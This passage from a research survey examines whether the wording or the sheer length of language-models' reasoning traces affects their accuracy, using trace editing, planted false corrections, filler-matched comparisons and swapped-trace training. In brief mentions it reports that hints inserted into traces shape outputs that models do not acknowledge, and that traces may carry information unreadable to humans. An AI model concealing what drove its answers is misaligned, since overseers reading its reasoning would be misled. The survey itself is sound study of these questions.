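Zheng and colleagues provide more direct evidence by shortening traces while a model was still reasoning. They trained a small add-on that periodically deletes redundant passages and left the reasoning model itself unchanged. Qwen3-8B's average score on six sets of hard problems rose from 44.2% to 48.1%. The same add-on raised a much larger DeepSeek model's score on one set from 83.5% to 85.9%. Since the add-on only edited the traces, something in the deleted text must have been lowering these models' scores.

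The gain may have come from shortening the text, but the add-on selected passages by their content, so it could also have removed mistakes and abandoned ideas. The choice of tokens evidently mattered, because two methods that deleted tokens according to how much attention they had received lowered Qwen3-8B's average to 42.1% and 37.7% and often sent it into loops. To measure the effect of length alone, researchers could replace the redundant passages with neutral text of the same length and check how much of the gain remains.

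## Changing what the tokens say while keeping their number fixed

Researchers can test whether content matters while keeping the length of the reasoning fixed. Any reliable difference in accuracy between traces of equal length contradicts the claim that only the number of tokens matters, whether or not accuracy declines as reasoning gets longer. The test also needs fewer assumptions than the argument from decline. It doesn't assume free disposal, because neither trace has surplus tokens. And when experimenters assign the traces, harder cases can't end up with more tokens.

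Even fillers vary in their effects, so the best evidence for the content account is that the answer changes to match a specific value in the text, or that accuracy depends on whether the text is true. Few experiments match length exactly, so we also have to check whether the remaining difference in length could explain the result.

### Earlier mistakes in a conversation

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long task that requires no planning. The prompt lists 100 common five-letter words and assigns each a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model receives one word, adds its number to a running total and replies with only the new total. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

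Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which might be due to the conversation's length or to the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them were wrong. By turn 100, every version of the history contained the same number of replies, each a single total, so the token counts must have been almost the same. They scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its previous total, so an old mistake did not by itself make later answers wrong.

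Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong replies rose. Length had an effect too, since smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the whole history was correct. But this effect shrank as models got larger. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, yet mistakes in the history still made them less accurate. We can write the decline as

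fall by turn 100 = (accuracy on turn 1 − accuracy after a correct history) + (accuracy after a correct history − accuracy after a history with mistakes)

where the first bracket is the effect of length and the second is the effect of the mistakes. For the largest models the first bracket is close to zero. Their accuracy can therefore fall over a long conversation almost entirely because of what the earlier text says.

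Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a language model continues a text in the most likely way, and that after many wrong totals another wrong total becomes more likely. The mistakes needn't be biased towards any particular number, so a decline caused by content can still consist of scattered errors. This is a form of noise accumulation in which each mistake raises the risk of the next.

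Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and a shorter window worked better. The task requires only the last total, so the model still had everything it needed, and it saw fewer of its own mistakes. But a shorter window also shortens the context, so this result, unlike those from the artificial histories, doesn't separate the effect of content from the effect of length.

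With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh, and its traces did not refer back to its previous answers. Gemma 3 models, which have no thinking mode, were prompted to write out their steps but still did worse after a history with mistakes, even when the experimenters generated matching steps for the past replies.

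In thinking mode, then, these models can disregard mistakes in their earlier replies. That may not hold for mistakes in the reasoning they are currently writing, because those stay in context until the model answers.

### A false correction inside the trace

Zhou and colleagues tested that case with the 1.5-billion-parameter model whose lost answers they had counted. They chose 90 points in its traces where it already had the correct answer to a MATH-500 problem. At each point, they inserted a sentence in which the model appears to notice an error and names a wrong answer as the correct one. The wrong answer was either one the model had previously given to that problem or the whole number next to the correct answer.

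When the researchers forced an answer immediately after this sentence, the model gave the correct answer in 32.2% of cases and the planted wrong answer in 64.4%. When they let it continue reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time and the planted one 5.0% of the time. Continuing from the same points without the false correction, it ended with the correct answer 94.4% of the time.

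The false correction made the trace one sentence longer, so the design doesn't strictly match length. But one extra sentence of neutral text would be unlikely to turn most correct answers into wrong ones, and the number of tokens can't explain why the wrong answer was the planted number. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), whose title states its findings, used a similar method on larger models. The researchers inserted hints into the thinking of DeepSeek R1 and two Qwen3 models and counted how often an expected element disappeared from the response.

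The near-complete recovery matters as much as the initial effect. A model that answers immediately may largely copy the last candidate in the text, whereas one that keeps reasoning can check that candidate against its earlier work. In this test, the earlier work had already led to the right answer and contradicted the planted sentence. Recovery may be harder when the misleading material is part of the question, as in the counting task with distractors, or when the model has built several steps on a mistake. The test therefore shows that false content can determine an answer, but that the effect of one false statement usually fades as the model keeps reasoning.

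### The same plan at different lengths

The reverse experiment keeps the reasoning the same and changes its length. Wang and Reid had 25 models answer the same questions many times. From each model's answers, they selected pairs of traces that followed the same plan, with one trace at least 1.5 times as long as the other. A language model judged whether the plans matched, and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the judgment as a check. The table shows how much more accurate the longer traces were on MATH-500, in percentage points.

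| Models | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled from DeepSeek R1 | +1.9 | +3.2 |
| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models without reasoning training | +0.4 | −2.4 |

When the plan was the same, trace length made almost no difference to accuracy for most reasoning models. But in ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, longer traces tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25. On GSM8K, longer traces helped a few models more, including Mistral 7B, which gained 7.9 points.

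However, the pairs differed in content. Some of the longer traces included additional checks, while others only restated or elaborated on the same steps. Labellers who did not know which answers were correct found that checking distinguished the pairs in which the longer trace did better from those in which it did worse, most clearly in the models distilled from R1. Restating and elaborating did not distinguish them. So where longer traces helped, the gain was associated with the content of the extra tokens.

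A defender of the computation account could reply that these models may already have had all the computation they could use, so 50% more tokens would add nothing. They could also reply that the selection of pairs may hide harm, because if longer reasoning leads a model to abandon a good plan, its trace no longer matches the shorter one and is excluded from the comparison. The results are therefore evidence against extra tokens generally helping or hurting accuracy, but they don't rule out a decline caused by a change of plan.

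In a second experiment, the researchers supplied the reasoning themselves. They took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, removed the final step and had another model rewrite each solution at several lengths. The shortest version averaged 19 words and a longer one about 139. They also padded the shortest version to about 119 words with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The model then had to answer immediately.

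The 139-word reasoning was more accurate than the padded version in all six models, by 2 to 25 points. It was about 20 words longer, but the extra length can't explain much of the difference, because adding around 100 words of padding changed accuracy by only −2.5 to +4.9 points. Both versions expressed the same calculation, so the advantage came from additional wording about the problem, not additional results.

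Replacing one correct step with a false one comes closest to changing only the content. It lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 20 points in every model tested. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, models given a corrupted trace scored 9 to 34 points lower than with no reasoning, and little better than chance. As in the test with the false correction, the models had no chance to recover before answering.

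### Removing failed branches

Reasoning models often try an approach, abandon it and try another. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) tested whether abandoned attempts continue to affect what follows. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to turn each reasoning trace into a graph of steps and mark the branches that the reasoning model had abandoned. Across ten models, the share of steps in these branches predicted wrong answers more consistently than length did, even among answers to the same question.

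They then edited traces that had ended in a wrong answer, 80 from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, all on competition mathematics. They cut each trace off after a failed branch and had the model continue it eight times with the branch left in, eight times with the branch deleted, and eight times with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the continuations reached the correct answer.

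| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Short summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt biases later reasoning even after the model has backtracked. But deletion also shortens the trace, so the gain could partly come from having fewer tokens.

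The summaries help a little with this problem. In three of the four comparisons, the summary preserved more than 80% of the gain. We would expect this whether length or the details of the failed attempt caused the harm. In the remaining comparison, the first failed branch of gpt-oss-120b, the summary preserved only 1.5 points of the 8.4-point gain. A short summary adds few tokens, so the harm in that case probably came from including any information about the failed attempt.

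The choice of traces also limits the conclusion. Traces that ended in a wrong answer are likely to contain unusually harmful passages, so deleting almost any part of them might help. In successful traces, a failed branch may be useful because it can keep the model from repeating a failed approach. To control for length and selection, researchers could delete either a failed branch or an equally long passage from outside the failed branches, in both successful and unsuccessful traces. If deleting the failed branch still helped more, the difference would have to come from the branch's content.

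### Training on traces from other problems

The best evidence against the content account comes from models trained on traces with the wrong content. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, each model wrote out a search in the format of A\*, a standard algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising cell. Some models trained on the correct search for each maze. For others, the researchers swapped the searches at random between mazes, so each trace described a different maze from the one in the question.

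The models with swapped traces did at least as well as those with correct traces on mazes like the ones they had trained on. In one set of mazes, they found a valid path 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for models with correct traces and 10.0% for models that learned only the solutions. In a second set, they found one 89.1% of the time, compared with 56.2% for models with correct traces. Further training with rewards for valid paths raised accuracy on the first set to 99.5% with swapped traces and 89.6% with correct ones.

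When the training data mixed the two kinds of trace, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces rose. The researchers take this as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness.

These results indicate that a trace can help a model without meaning anything useful to a human reader. So even when a trace looks sensible, good performance after it doesn't prove that the model relied on the steps as a reader would understand them.

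The results also support the computation account more directly. The researchers assigned the traces at random, so the trace in each training example contained no information about its maze. A model that imitates this data perfectly will write equally uninformative traces, which are just long filler. If accuracy still rises from 10% to 83%, the benefit may well come from the extra token positions.

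But the experiment leaves open whether the trace influences the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues varied the traces in training and measured how well the resulting models performed, which doesn't show what would happen if someone changed a trained model's trace. The tokens might carry information about the maze that the model uses to give its path, in a code no reader would recognize, especially after training that rewards correct paths. Or practice in writing searches might have taught the model general facts about mazes that would help even without a trace. Replacing the trace with another of equal length just before the model gives its path would test the first possibility, and asking for the path without a trace would test the second.

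A model trained on correct traces might even do worse because it relies on their content. If its search goes wrong in an unfamiliar kind of maze, it may carry the mistake into its answer, whereas a model trained on swapped traces would not have learned to rely on what it writes. This would fit the results on cave-like mazes that neither model had seen in training. Among models trained on the second set, those trained on swapped traces scored 95.4% and those trained on correct traces scored 62.1%. It would also mean that trace content influences only the model trained on correct traces.

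The finding doesn't hold for every task. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the maze study, repeated the swap with computer-generated word problems. Each problem defines quantities, such as the number of organs in an animal, in terms of one another, and the model must calculate one of them. The table shows the accuracy of the models, which all had 124 million parameters and trained on problems with up to 15 operations. A model that always answered zero would get about 15%.

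| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

The models with swapped traces did slightly worse than models with no trace. Both solved most of the problems that had few operations. On this task, traces without information about the problem did not improve accuracy, while correct traces raised it from 25% to 99% on the longest problems in the training range.

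The form of the answer may explain the contrast. A path through a maze is a sequence of moves, so the model still writes many informative tokens after the trace, while the answer to a word problem is a single number. No experiment has tested this explanation.

Scrambling the traces controls for length better than any other comparison in these two studies. Puduppully and colleagues kept all the tokens in the affected sentences but put them in random order. Scrambling the first 30% of the sentences lowered accuracy on the longest training problems from 98.8% to 74.9%, so the order of the tokens carried information that the model could use. Still, 74.9% is three times the accuracy without a trace, even though every trace from this model contained an unreadable block and none was a valid solution.

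A checker can also reject a trace that doesn't mislead the model. In one of the paper's examples, two quantities both equal 21, so a step that uses the wrong one still gets the right result. On the hardest problems, which have 23 operations, a model trained only on valid traces produced an invalid trace with 31.6% of its correct answers. Half of these traces used wrong quantities but made no arithmetic or formal error. An invalid derivation can therefore still have useful content.

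*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) describes an experiment that matched length token for token but measured persuasion instead of accuracy. A model persuaded another 65.8% of the time with its own reasoning, 62.3% with padding of the same length, and 70.9% with its conclusion repeated to fill the same length. Substituting another model's reasoning made it much less persuasive. The content made a difference, but the model's own reasoning was only slightly more persuasive than padding. Persuasion may not depend on intermediate results the way a calculation does.

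### From harmful content to helpful content

False or distracting text can clearly make a model's answers worse, but this doesn't show that true text makes them better. A driver who knows the way home gains nothing from correct road signs, but a false sign may still mislead her.

Suppose a model scores 60% without reasoning, 80% with it, and 50% when one of the reasoning steps is false. The 30-point drop shows that the answer depends on the content of the steps. But the original 20-point gain could still come from the extra token positions, if the content of correct steps neither helps nor hurts.

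In practice, a model may also depend on what its trace says without gaining significantly from writing it out. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested the open model Olmo 3 7B on adding numbers of up to six digits. The tests were run after each of three successive training stages, which were imitating good answers, learning from preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning with checkable results. Dalton blocked attention to selected statements in the trace, which leaves the number of tokens unchanged, and measured how much the predictions for later steps or the answer shifted. Blocking statements about carried digits had a larger effect after the second and third stages than after the first. The versions from those two stages depended on the content of their traces to a similar degree, but only the version from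 the third gained significantly from writing out its steps, by 6.2 points.

Blocking attention to a statement also hides any results the network stored at those positions, so this method can't show that the words themselves mattered. Dalton's other experiment is better evidence that the content of a trace helps. Each of the three versions of the model answered after receiving traces written by the others. All three were more accurate with traces from the final version, and they did about equally well when given the same traces, so the trace mattered more than which version received it. However, Dalton did not match the traces for length.

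To find out how much of the benefit comes from content, we can divide it into two parts:

Acc(reasoning) − Acc(no reasoning) = [Acc(filler) − Acc(no reasoning)] + [Acc(reasoning) − Acc(filler)]

When the filler is as long as the reasoning, the first bracket is the benefit of the extra positions and the second is the benefit of the reasoning's content. We can't use a false step to estimate either bracket, because it doesn't appear in the equation. The filler experiments showed that the size of the first bracket depends on the model and the task.

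Wang and Reid's results suggest that the second bracket is large for the models they used, although they did not test filler alone. Nineteen words of condensed solution raised accuracy on GSM8K by 5 to 73 points over no reasoning, and adding about 100 words of padding had almost no further effect. However, the solutions came from the answer key, so they gave the model information it might not have worked out on its own. The experiment therefore shows that a model can benefit from the content of a good trace, but it does not show that the model's own traces help in the same way.

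They also shortened models' own reasoning from about 300 words to 27 while keeping the steps of the calculation, and found no detectable loss of accuracy on 300 problems. If most of the benefit came from the number of tokens, removing nine-tenths of them should have lowered accuracy. But this isn't conclusive either, because a model may need only a few extra positions to get the full benefit of computation. The missing comparison is 27 words of filler on the same problems, which would show how much of the benefit remains without the calculation steps.
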